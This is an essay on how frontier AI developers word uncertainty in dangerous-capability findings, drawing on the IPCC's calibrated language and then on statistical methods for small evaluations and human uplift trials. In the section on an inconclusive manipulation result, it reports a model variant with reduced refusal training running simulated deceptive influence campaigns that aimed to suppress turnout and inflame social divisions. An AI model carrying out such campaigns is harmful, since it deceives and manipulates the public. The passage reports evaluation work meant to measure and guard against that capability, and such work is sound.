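In a 2017 study, Katharine Mach and colleagues counted the scale terms in the Fourth and Fifth Reports. They found that report authors were using more terms overall, increasingly preferred confidence terms, and put fewer low-certainty statements in the summaries. *Confident, likely, or both?* (Janzwood, 2020) extended the count to three special reports from 2018 and 2019, on 1.5°C of warming, on land, and on the oceans and ice.

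The summaries in the Fourth Report averaged 4.3 uncertainty terms a page, and the two from 2019 had about 11. Confidence terms made up 79% of the terms in the 2018 summary, and 94% and 98.5% in the 2019 summaries. Ratings of evidence and agreement, which the InterAcademy Council had wanted in every summary, almost disappeared, with none in the 2018 summary and 1.5% and 0.5% of the terms in the 2019 summaries.

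Usage also varied widely within a single report. In the report on 1.5°C of warming, one chapter contained 71% of the likelihood terms, and its team included 42% of the report's authors who had experience in Working Group I. Some of this variation is appropriate, because physical scientists have more model results to turn into probabilities, but a count of terms can't separate the effect of the evidence from that of habit.

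Janzwood interviewed 14 people, most of whom had helped write the two 2019 reports. Most saw a likelihood as the output of a particular model or study, and confidence as their own judgement of the finding. One thought that "very confident" and "very likely" expressed similar levels of trust. Another said that their team had chosen "medium confidence" over a likelihood for its glacier projections because the models were simple, but hadn't done this consistently. Only two of the 14 had worked on a Working Group I report, so the interviews provide little evidence about the people who use likelihood terms most.

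The confusion was already visible in 2007, when Working Group II's summary called it "likely" that human-caused warming had discernibly influenced many physical and biological systems, and then assigned "high confidence" to almost the same finding.

Some chapter teams wrote their text first and added the terms later, once they knew which findings would go into the summary. They mostly blamed lack of time. Janzwood objects that judging the findings is the whole purpose of an assessment, so it can't be left to the final edit. *Opening up scientific assessments for policy* (2013), from the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, also lists expert judgements that readers can't follow as one of the most common weaknesses in scientific assessments.

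An AI company's biology and cybersecurity teams could likewise come to use the same uncertainty terms differently. One of Janzwood's interviewees suggested having someone outside the chapter team do better editing in the final stages, which a developer with a few dozen findings could arrange much more easily than the IPCC.

The more serious problem is that weak findings tend to drop out of the summaries. Low-certainty terms were fairly common in the chapters but nearly absent from the summaries. Authors said that space was short and that they expected governments to ask why they were reporting things they didn't know. Those reasons are understandable, but leaving out weak findings makes the evidence look more solid in the summary than in the chapters. In an AI assessment, a weakly supported finding may be the one that matters most. If a company has tested a model's cyber skills thoroughly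 and its biological skills hardly at all, a summary limited to robust findings would leave out the biological hazard, which executives most need to ask about.

### Bargaining in the approval sessions

Government delegates approve each Summary for Policymakers line by line, in the presence of the scientists who drafted it. The sessions last for days and commonly end with an all-night meeting, so the InterAcademy Council worried that large delegations and the delegates with the most stamina could decide the wording. Respondents to its questionnaire raised more concerns about this stage than about any other part of the process. But the scientists can reject changes that conflict with the underlying report.

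*Uncertainty* follows the 2021 session on the Sixth Report's physical-science summary, using the record in the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*. Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocally" in the statement on human influence. India argued that confidence and likelihood levels differed between the atmosphere, the ocean and the land. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, a co-chair of the Working Group, replied that this was a statement of fact, and the authors agreed with her. The delegates eventually accepted a compromise that named the atmosphere, ocean and land instead of the "climate system".

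Saudi Arabia argued that "dominant" was not a calibrated term, and that "more than 50%" corresponded to "likely", not "very likely". On the IPCC's scale, a probability just above 50% is only "more likely than not". The 50% was also not a probability, but the share of a change that one cause explained. The session kept the word "main".

Germany pushed in the opposite direction. Its delegate asked why the summary called it "virtually certain" that land would keep warming more than the ocean, instead of stating this as a fact. The authors answered that natural variability could temporarily mask the difference in the near term or at low levels of warming, so the qualification stayed.

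*Uncertainty* interprets the Saudi interventions as a cynical use of precision to slow the proceedings. The record gives clearer evidence of the pattern of interventions than of the motive behind them. Janzwood's interviewees said that approval meetings rarely dwell on particular uncertainty terms, so the 2021 session may not be typical. Governments can also improve a text. During the review of the Fourth Report, India's government called the glacier claim "very drastic" and asked the writers to add a reference or delete it. They then cut and reworded that part of the draft summary but left the claim in the chapter.

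AI evaluators face a less public version of this bargaining when a developer's lawyers and communications staff approve a report before publication, as OpenAI's did with METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the IPCC's process, scientists can refuse a wording, and outsiders can consult a record of who asked for what. Evaluators could ask for both when they negotiate access to a model.

### What reporters did with the terms

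Newspaper reports of the glacier sentence differed in how sure they made the IPCC sound. In the New York Times, Rosenthal (2010), in *U.N. Panel's Glacier Warning Is Criticized as Exaggerated*, wrote that the IPCC had called the disappearance "very likely". The Sunday Times quoted the IPCC's phrase correctly but said the IPCC defined it as a probability above 90%. In the Independent, Doyle (2010) opened *Himalayan glacier melt overstated* by saying, without giving a probability, that the IPCC had projected that the glaciers "could all vanish".

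Specialists made the same mistake. Nine years later, ConservationBytes' *Even the IPCC undersells the climate emergency* (2019), a post by scientists who had just published a study of the IPCC's language, again gave the wording as "very likely" with a 90–100% chance. (It also gave the intended date as 2305, when Kotlyakov had written 2350.)

Even correct terms can be hard to report. Future Earth's *Medium confusion*, a 2014 article by the science writer Jon Turney, examines a passage on tipping points, the thresholds beyond which parts of the climate system change abruptly. The passage says that the warming needed to trigger them remains uncertain but that the risk of crossing several of them rises with temperature, and it ends with "(medium confidence)". Turney couldn't tell whether the rating applied to the uncertainty, the rising risk, or both, and a journalist on a deadline would probably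 leave the rating out.

This is easier to prevent than a misquotation. If an AI report says that a model can find software flaws but probably can't exploit them in a defended network, each half of that finding needs its own rating. The report could also include a one-sentence version of the finding that contains the rating, so that reporters have an accurate short version to copy.

### Too cautious or too certain?

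Critics have accused the IPCC both of understating the danger and of overstating what it knows. Herrando-Pérez et al. (2019) made the first charge in the journal *BioScience*, after counting the terms in the Fifth Report's volume on physical science. The average confidence rating was medium, and "likely" and "unlikely" dominated the likelihood terms. The categories of greatest certainty never reached 8% of the total. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues had expected far more of the strongest terms, since scientists overwhelmingly agree that humans are changing the climate.

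A post on ConservationBytes attributes the understatement of climate risks to the scale itself as well as to outside pressure. Readers may fix on the lower end of a range such as 66–100%. A plane with a 66–100% chance of crashing sounds safer than one with a 99–100% chance, although both ranges include 100%. Scientists also have more reason to avoid exaggerating than understating, because political and economic lobbies attack them for exaggeration, while only a few colleagues object to understatement. The post cites later research that projected about 15% more warming than the IPCC had, and an expert survey that put the lower bounds of sea-level rise more than 10 centimetres higher.

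The word count is weak evidence for this charge. A volume on physical science includes many findings about aerosols, past climates and regional trends, and many of these are uncertain. Medium ratings are too cautious only if the findings prove correct more often than the ratings imply. Authors can also state a finding as fact, without a term from the scale, as they did with "unequivocal" in 2021. This answers the post's complaint that the scale has no category for complete certainty. The comparisons with later research are better evidence, but there are only two.

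The charge of overstated certainty rests mainly on the statements the InterAcademy Council criticised. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency also found that Working Group II's 2007 summary concentrated more on negative effects than the chapters did, an approach governments had agreed to. The main reply is that the errors didn't affect the central conclusions, and the Dutch agency accepted this. That is a good answer to people who thought the errors discredited climate science, but readers can't use it to decide whether to trust a particular "high confidence" rating.

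Critics can be right both that an assessment is overconfident and that it understates the danger. The InterAcademy Council cites studies in which experts who settled on probabilities informally gave less weight to extreme outcomes than experts who followed a formal procedure. A group that gives extreme outcomes too little weight is too sure of its central estimate, and if the extreme outcomes are the harmful ones, it also understates the danger.

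An AI safety team that agrees on "about 1%" in a meeting could make both mistakes at once. To find them, the team would do better to ask whether its range is wide enough, because asking whether it was cautious enough wouldn't reveal them. It would also do better to keep its ratings to compare with what users later get the model to do. AI developers can often make that comparison within months, while climate scientists may wait decades.

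### Low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes

By its Sixth Assessment Report, the IPCC had a better way to handle what the 2007 sea-level range left out. The physical-science volume, published in 2021, treats "low-likelihood, high-impact" outcomes separately from its main projections. These outcomes include ice-sheet collapse, abrupt changes in ocean circulation, and warming well beyond the "very likely" range.

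For very high emissions, the volume gives a "likely" sea-level rise of roughly 0.6 to 1 metre by 2100. It adds that a rise approaching 2 metres cannot be ruled out, because scientists understand some ice-sheet processes so poorly, and it assigns low confidence to that figure. Giving this figure separately made it possible to include processes that nobody could assign a probability to, without stretching the main range to cover them. It also lets planners see both numbers and why they are separate.

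In Turney's article, James Painter, who studies how journalists report climate risk, had given a reason for such statements. Policymakers who hear only that an event has a low probability may stop worrying about it. If they also hear that scientists have high confidence that its consequences would be severe, they might "sit up and take notice".

The label "low-likelihood" is misleading because the IPCC uses it both for outcomes judged improbable and for outcomes whose probability is not well known. The 2-metre rise is in the category because ice sheets are poorly understood. AI evaluators should avoid this ambiguity by listing "we judge this improbable" and "we can't estimate how probable this is" as separate entries. The developer that never tested bench work could report its planning result with the interval, then list successful help at the bench as a severe possibility that it has not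 assessed, without giving a probability.

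## State the finding as a claim that could be wrong

A team needs a definite claim before it can calculate an interval or choose a confidence level. The team should write the finding so that another team's results could show it to be false, to avoid the vagueness that the InterAcademy Council criticised in the IPCC's summary. This usually means naming the model version, its safeguards, the people who might use it, the task, the comparison and the threshold.

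### One sentence in five drafts

A developer might write "Testing found low biological risk" after a trial like this one. It recruited 60 people with science degrees but no training in virology. Half could use the model, and the rest had only the internet. Each person wrote a plan for growing a harmless virus, and experts judged whether it would work. Staff had decided beforehand that a doubling of the success rate would be a warning sign for the company's biology threshold. Seven of the 30 people with the model succeeded, compared with 5 of the 30 without it.

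1. "Model X gave people little help with a biology task." Nobody measured the chance of harm, so "risk" has to go.
2. "The March 3 version of Model X, with its safeguards off, gave people little help with a biology task." Other versions might behave differently.
3. "The March 3 version of Model X, with its safeguards off, gave people with science degrees but no virology training little help in planning how to grow a harmless virus." This draft adds the people and the task.
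4. "With the March 3 version of Model X, safeguards off, 7 of 30 people with science degrees but no virology training wrote a workable plan for growing a harmless virus. With only the internet, 5 of 30 did." The comparison replaces "little help".
5. The last draft keeps those two sentences and adds the threshold: "This is less than the doubling we had set as a warning sign for our biology threshold, but the trial was too small to exclude a doubling."

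The final version is much longer and less comforting, but another team could repeat the trial, find that 15 of 30 people succeed with the model, and have good grounds to dispute the claim. The word "low" had also hidden that the trial couldn't show whether the model was near the threshold.

A finding can depend on which variant of a model was tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products that share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic also tested a "helpful-only" variant, which had reduced training to refuse harmful requests. It ran simulated political influence campaigns very well, while the fully trained versions refused to take part. "The model can run influence campaigns" and "the model refuses to run influence campaigns" are therefore both accurate, but they describe different variants.

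The choice of comparison can matter just as much. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) includes a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge. Every model scored above 63%, the mark for an individual at the 80th percentile of PhD experts, but below 80%, the mark experts reached when OpenAI took their most common answer to each question. A writer could honestly report the models as above or below expert level, depending on which mark they used.

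The way evaluators count refusals can change whether a model's score reaches a threshold. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 63% on the laboratory-knowledge test, below the company's indicative threshold of 80%. Astra had refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted refusals as correct, to avoid underestimating the model, the score rose to 90%. A report that gives only one of these scores should state how the evaluators counted refusals.

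### Five claims that reports blur

Developers use several phrases for "we didn't find the dangerous ability", and these commit them to very different things.

| Wording | What the developer asserts | Evidence it needs | Which way the burden of proof runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We found no evidence" | The team looked and found nothing | A description of the search and of how large an ability it would probably have caught | The developer must show that the search was good enough to matter |
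| "The model cannot" | Nobody could get this ability out of the model | Intensive elicitation of every relevant kind, or proof that the model lacks something the task requires | The developer must exclude every route, and one success refutes the claim |
| "The threshold is not crossed" | The model falls short of a written definition | Results for the definition's requirements, with a margin for what the tests missed | The developer must show that the model falls short |
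| "We cannot rule it out" | The evidence doesn't show that the model falls short | The results that came close, and the standard that would have ruled it out | Doubt counts as crossing until someone shows otherwise |
| "Inconclusive" | The test can't settle the question | The reason it can't, and a description of a test that could | Undetermined, unless the developer adds a rule for the meantime |

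"We found no evidence" is an easy claim to make truthfully, since a developer could make it after running one weak test. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings.

Evaluations rarely justify saying that a model cannot do something. In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI wrote that no model "is able to solve" a simulated attack on a small retailer's network without being given part of the solution. It ran 30 trials in each configuration. "No model solved it in our trials" would have been accurate and consistent with OpenAI's caution that its results were probably lower bounds.

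A claim that a model hasn't crossed a threshold is only as testable as the definition of the threshold. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not cross its threshold for automated AI research because it saw no sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI, and because the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers. Both reasons are useful because evidence could show them to be false. But outsiders can't fully check the first because Anthropic removed many of its measurements of research speed from the public version of its August risk report.

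OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capability is also fairly specific. A model meets it if, without a person guiding it, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in "many" well-protected critical systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given a general goal. A critic could reasonably ask how many systems count as "many", which is more useful than arguing about whether a model is "dangerous".

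### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Two decisions in 2025 made precautionary classification a regular practice. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that Anthropic "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard" and calls the safeguards a "precautionary measure". It states that Opus 4 was clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some of the weapons-related proxy tasks, and reports that some outside red-teamers found the model qualitatively different from any they had tested. It does not claim that Opus 4 could help a novice build a weapon, or give a probability that it could.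 Anthropic was still evaluating the model and said it might return to the earlier safeguards if they proved sufficient.

Anthropic was less clear about whether it had a choice. In its announcement, Anthropic said its policy *requires* stronger safeguards when a model reaches a threshold, or when the company has "not yet determined" that the model is sufficiently far below it. Opus 4 seems to fit that description. But the company then justified the decision by saying the policy *allows* it to err on the side of caution. The distinction matters to anyone checking whether Anthropic follows its policy, because a company can reverse a voluntary precaution more freely than a required one.

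In July, OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent, a tool that browses the web and completes tasks for its user, as High capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, its threshold for High. It chose "a precautionary approach" because its previous models were already close to that threshold. Recent improvements might each look minor, but several together could move a model past it.

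The evidence was mixed. ChatGPT agent was no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, gave the agent ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature, and it answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier o3 averaged 1.5. Seven experts who tried the agent thought it could substantially help people who already had laboratory experience, but they also found errors that could set back even a semi-experienced user by months. So "no definitive evidence" meant that there was some evidence, and OpenAI's readers needed to know what would have counted as definitive, such as a particular result in a laboratory trial.

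Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had classified the tool as High and explained that "this means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. Fortune had presented the category's definition as a finding about the model. The mistake is understandable, since people normally expect the members of a category to fit its definition. NTI's *Risky Business*, from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, kept the qualification and praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. A label such as "treated as High" would have made Fortune's reading less likely, because the label itself would have shown that the rating was a precaution.

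### How three developers word a threshold finding

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) calls the most serious thresholds in the company's framework "critical capability levels". An earlier version of the framework also described an "alert threshold", a test result that serves as a warning that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests.

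According to ConductAtlas' archive record, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, the February 2026 model card reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyber capability but not the critical level. Google DeepMind (2025) added another category, "tracked capability levels", in an April 2026 update to its framework announcement.

The table compares that card with the September 2026 cards for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.1.

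| Model | Threshold reached | Precaution or open question | Threshold not reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cyber alert threshold | None in the archive's summary | Cyber critical capability level |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cyber | Biology "precautionarily treated as High" | High in AI self-improvement |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Help with known chemical and biological weapons, according to the summary | The same ability "conservatively treated" as present, according to the body; manipulation "inconclusive" | Automated AI research; novel chemical and biological weapons |

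Google's alert threshold has an advantage over "we cannot rule it out" because it is a positive claim about a test result, which a reader with access to the result and the preset mark could check. However, it does not indicate how strong the evidence is that the model remains below the critical level.

OpenAI and Anthropic both used firmer language in their summaries than in their detailed sections. OpenAI wrote at the start of its preparedness section that Astra "reaches" the High level in biology and chemistry. In the detailed assessment, it wrote that the model should be "precautionarily treated as High" and that laboratory trials might change this conclusion. Astra scored above the indicative thresholds on three of the four tests for High, but OpenAI suspected that two of them had become too easy to be useful.

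Anthropic wrote in its executive summary that Mythos 5.1 "has" the ability to help people with basic training make known weapons. But in the body of the card, Anthropic wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes this threshold.

The summaries in both cards presented a precaution as a finding, as Fortune had the year before. The companies may have considered the difference unimportant because the safeguards were the same either way. But outsiders who want to know what AI can do will quote the summary. An editor should therefore compare the summary's verbs with those in the detailed section, and change "has" or "reaches" to "is treated as having reached" wherever the detailed section supports only that.

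### An inconclusive result on manipulation

Anthropic's manipulation finding is a useful test of the word "inconclusive". To reach the company's higher threshold, Tier 2, a model must be able to run a deceptive influence operation from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

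To test this, Anthropic put the helpful-only variant in a simulated social media environment with obstacles such as account bans, and told it to run campaigns lasting several weeks. One scenario aimed to reduce turnout for a candidate, and the other aimed to inflame social divisions. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at three levels of difficulty and scored the campaigns out of 32. At the hardest level, the variant's median scores were 29.5 and 28.5, compared with 23.5 and 26 for Claude Opus 5. Both scores for the new model were in the range Anthropic associates with Tier 2.

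Anthropic gave two reasons for not concluding that the model had reached the threshold. First, the scores were close to the maximum, so the test no longer distinguished well between levels of ability near the threshold. Second, Claude simulated the targets, so nobody knows whether real people would have trusted the model or kept their new beliefs.

The lack of human targets is a much better reason than the near-maximum score to doubt that the model reached Tier 2, because Tier 2 depends on effects on people, which the test didn't measure. A score near the maximum makes it hard to tell how far above the threshold a model is, but it is only a weak reason to doubt that the model reached it.

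The word "inconclusive" also leaves the burden of proof unclear. When Anthropic was unsure about weapons in 2025, it treated Opus 4 as if it needed the stronger safeguards. For manipulation, it wrote that it did not believe the model had "conclusively surpassed" the threshold, which places the burden on showing that the model is dangerous. It also said it was improving its safeguards and developing a more realistic test. There may be good reasons to treat the two hazards differently, since a biological attack could kill far more people, but readers still need to know which rule applies until the better test is ready.

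A clearer version would be: "Without its refusal training, the model scored in the Tier 2 range on a simulated campaign. We have not tested its effect on people, so we don't know whether it meets the rest of the definition. Until we do, we will apply these safeguards." The developer would then have to list them.

This uncertainty is easier to handle now that Anthropic relies less on a yes-or-no threshold. In 2025 the main question was whether a model needed the next safety level. In the September 2026 card, Anthropic said it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold if suitable safeguards are already in place. It also rates the remaining risk, for example describing catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "low, but still not negligible". And it gave Mythos 5.1 extra biology safeguards even though it judged the model below the threshold for novel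 weapons.

This is a sensible way to manage risk, because protection shouldn't depend entirely on which side of an unclear threshold a model falls. But it can make findings harder to test. Someone can use data to refute "the model does not double the pace of our research", but they can refute "the risk is low" only if the developer has defined "low".

### Can "we cannot rule it out" be wrong?

Precautionary wording is open to the objection that nothing could refute it. If the model turns out to be harmless, the developer can say it couldn't have known this at the time, and if someone uses the model to build a weapon, the developer was right not to rule it out. Such wording also seems to apply to any model, however weak, because nobody can prove that no one will ever find a dangerous use for it. Some readers may take the wording as a hint that the danger is probable.

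Defenders can reply that the sentence states a decision rule, not a factual claim. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, stronger safeguards applied unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Critics can ask whether this rule is wise and whether the company followed it, but asking for evidence against it makes no sense because a rule is neither true nor false.

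The reply is right about the decision, but "We could not rule it out" also describes the state of the evidence, and that description can be wrong. It would be wrong if the company's tests had in fact met its standard for ruling the ability out. The phrase also carried some information in practice, because it applied to Claude Opus 4 but not to two other models. Anthropic had judged Claude Sonnet 3.7 to be far enough below the threshold, and found that Claude Sonnet 4, which it tested alongside Opus 4, did not approach it. It also ruled out the need to give Opus 4 the next level of safeguards, ASL-4.

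Outsiders had no measure of "sufficiently far", so they couldn't tell whether Opus 4 was on the correct side of the line. This made the claim testable in principle but hardly at all in practice.

The objection also becomes stronger with time. OpenAI repeated its sentence about ChatGPT agent almost word for word for its GPT-5 reasoning model. By September 2026, Anthropic was applying the precaution to Mythos 5.1 partly because the model was generally more capable than earlier models under the same precaution. That is a reasonable basis for keeping safeguards, but a classification passed from one model to the next can last for years without anyone finding out whether the original worry was correct.

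A developer can avoid most of this by separating the finding from the decision. For the invented trial, it could write: "We rule out the threshold only if a trial excludes a doubling of novices' success. Our trial of 60 people did not exclude one, so we are applying the stronger safeguards until a larger trial is complete." An outsider could challenge the finding by reanalysing the data, or the decision by arguing that the standard is too strict or too lax.

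## Calculate the uncertainty in the measured result

Once a team has written a finding that others could test, it can calculate how far the measured number might be from the one that unlimited testing would give. This calculation covers only sampling error, so the team has to judge the effects of weak elicitation or a badly chosen task separately. The calculation is still worth doing first because sampling error alone is often larger than readers expect.

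### Twenty failures in a row

In the earlier example, a model failed all 20 attempts at a proxy task. The observed success rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. Suppose the model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, independently of the others. The probability of 20 failures is then (1 − p)^20.

If p were 50%, that would be about one in a million, so the team can safely reject such a high value. If p were 5%, it would be 36%, so the team can't reject 5%. The usual cut-off is the value of p that gives 20 straight failures only a 5% chance:

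- (1 − p)^20 = 0.05
- 1 − p = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.861
- p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

The team can report "0 successes in 20 attempts, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 14%". A one-sided bound puts the whole 5% allowance for error at the upper end. A two-sided 95% interval puts 2.5% at each end, which raises the upper limit to 17% by the same method, so the report should state which one it gives.

More attempts help a great deal. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. After 100 straight failures the upper bound falls to about 3%, and after 300 to about 1%. (A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of attempts.)

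If the 20 attempts were four runs at each of five tasks, they would be much weaker evidence about the wider ability, because a model that fails a task once will probably fail it the other three times too.

### The standard error of a benchmark score

The standard error is the usual measure of sampling error for a score on a question set. It describes how much the score would typically vary if the team drew new sets of questions of the same size. For questions marked right or wrong, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the fraction of questions answered correctly and n is the number of questions.

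A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so it runs from about 50% to 70%. Halving its width would take 400 questions, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions with every score. The reporting checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) includes uncertainty measures and the number of runs.

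Running each question several times reduces the error from the model's inconsistency, but not the error from the choice of questions. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is spread evenly, a second answer to each question cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, but more answers can never cut it by more than two-thirds in total. A team shouldn't treat five answers to each of 100 questions as 500 questions, because answers to the same question aren't independent.

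### Related questions count for less

The same problem arises when questions share a source, such as a passage of text or a laboratory protocol. A single error in interpreting a protocol may lead a model to answer every question about it incorrectly. Survey statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent questions as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of questions, m is the number per source, and ρ measures how similar the results are for questions from the same source. This number equals n when ρ is 0 and falls as ρ rises. For example, 100 questions split evenly across 10 sources are equivalent to 10 independent questions when ρ is 1.

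Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group. The term is positive when the model scores above its average on both questions or below it on both. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured how the number of templates used to generate school maths problems affects the uncertainty in a small language model's score. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the score varied between draws with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary formula gave intervals of almost the same width in both cases, so its "95%" intervals for the 10-template sets contained the true score only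 about half the time. With Qiu's estimate of 0.74 for ρ, the 100 problems from 10 templates gave about as much information as 13 independent problems.

Clustered methods are also unreliable when there are very few groups. Qiu resampled whole templates, a method closely related to Miller's, and with 10 templates the intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time. Resampling whole repositories never worked on a set of software tasks drawn from a single code repository, because one repository contains no information about how repositories differ.

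Qiu estimates ρ from other data, such as earlier models' results on the same test, and widens the interval accordingly. This restored coverage to 93–98% for single attempts. It worked less well for the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts, where coverage on the 10-template set was only 76%. That measure better reflects the situation of an attacker who can keep trying, so safety teams should be wary of narrow intervals around it.

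### Small test sets need a different formula

The ordinary formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Dangerous capability tests are often small because experts have to write and mark them. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using the formula with fewer than a few hundred questions.

The ordinary formula is most obviously wrong when the model fails all 20 attempts. The score p is then 0, so p(1 − p) is also 0 and the interval has no width. A reader would conclude that the model is certain to fail every time. The table compares the ordinary formula with three alternatives.

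| Method | 95% interval for 0 of 20 | 95% interval for 1 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary formula | 0% to 0% | −5% to 15% |
| Wilson | 0% to 16% | 1% to 24% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 17% | 0.1% to 25% |
| Bayesian, all success rates equally probable beforehand | 0.1% to 16% | 1% to 24% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval. The Clopper–Pearson interval is safe but usually wider than necessary. They advise against bootstrapping, which estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the team's own results, because it also gives intervals that are too narrow. (Resampling 20 failures can only produce more failures.)

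In their simulations with 100 questions, the ordinary formula's 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. This shortfall is small, and much smaller than the one Qiu found from ignoring shared templates, but the simulations spread the true success rate evenly between 0 and 100%. Results on dangerous tasks are often close to zero, where the formula is least accurate. A model with a true success rate of 2% would score zero on 100 questions about 13% of the time, and the formula would then give an interval with no width. Standard software calculates the Wilson interval in one line, so there is little reason to use the ordinary formula.

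In Bowyer and colleagues' main test, only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage for small sets of related questions. However, they generated the data from that model, so the test favoured it.

### The benchmark's questions or the wider class

A score of 60% can describe either how well the model does on these particular test items or how well it would do on all the similar items that the test's designers might have written. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency as NIST AI 800-3, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy.

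Suppose a test has 50 questions, and a model always gets the same 30 right and the same 20 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 60%, with no sampling error, because every run gives the same result. Its generalized accuracy is much less certain, because the designers might have chosen 50 other questions that were easier or harder for this model. The ordinary formula gives a 95% interval from 46% to 74%. When a model's answers vary between runs, more runs can shrink the interval for benchmark accuracy almost to nothing, but only more questions can reduce the rest of the error in generalized accuracy.

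Two models can also differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work. A capability threshold is almost always about a general ability, not a list of questions, so safety reports will usually need the wider interval. A team that only wants to know whether a new version does better on the same test can use the narrower one.

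Keller and colleagues also recommend a generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty. The analyst estimates an ability for each AI model and treats the difficulties as random draws from a larger population of questions. The method uses the results of many AI models at once to estimate which questions are hard.

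They tried the method on 22 models and three benchmarks. Its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to simple averages but had narrower intervals. It also separated differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic problems, but their answers to any one table problem were more consistent. That difference would matter in a safety test. Suppose two models both average 10%, but one always solves the same tenth of the tasks while the other has a one-in-ten chance of solving any task. The second is a different hazard because an attacker can get it to complete any task by retrying.

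The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution of difficulties. The analyst can check some of these assumptions, but not whether the questions reflect the real ability. Jo and Wilson (2026) make the related point in *Position* that evaluators infer capability from scores and never measure it directly.

### Uplift trials and "no significant difference"

In a human uplift trial, both groups contribute sampling error. In the invented trial of 60 people, 7 of 30 succeeded with the model and 5 of 30 without it. Dividing the first success rate (23%) by the second (17%) gives a risk ratio of 1.4. A standard approximation puts the 95% interval for this ratio between 0.5 and 3.9, so the model might have halved people's success rate or nearly quadrupled it. If the success rates stayed the same, the developer would need about 250 people in each group to bring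 the upper limit down to 2.

Real trials have the same difficulty. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the 153-person laboratory trial that CSIS cited. The participants were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off.

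In a study by Hong and colleagues, participants worked alone in a laboratory over eight weeks on five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know who had used AI. The researchers had also registered their main outcome in advance, so they couldn't pick the most striking result afterwards.

The outcome was completing all three core tasks, which 4 of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, and the difference was not statistically significant.

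"Not significant" means only that a difference like this could easily arise by chance if AI had no effect. The interval includes both a three-quarters fall in the success rate and a rise to 2.6 times the rate without AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks proved far harder. At the success rate they saw without AI, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and the result would otherwise have been "not significant".

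Other results from the trial suggest some benefit. In the cell culture task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended nearly every session, but this is weaker evidence because excluding the others can unbalance the randomly assigned groups. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

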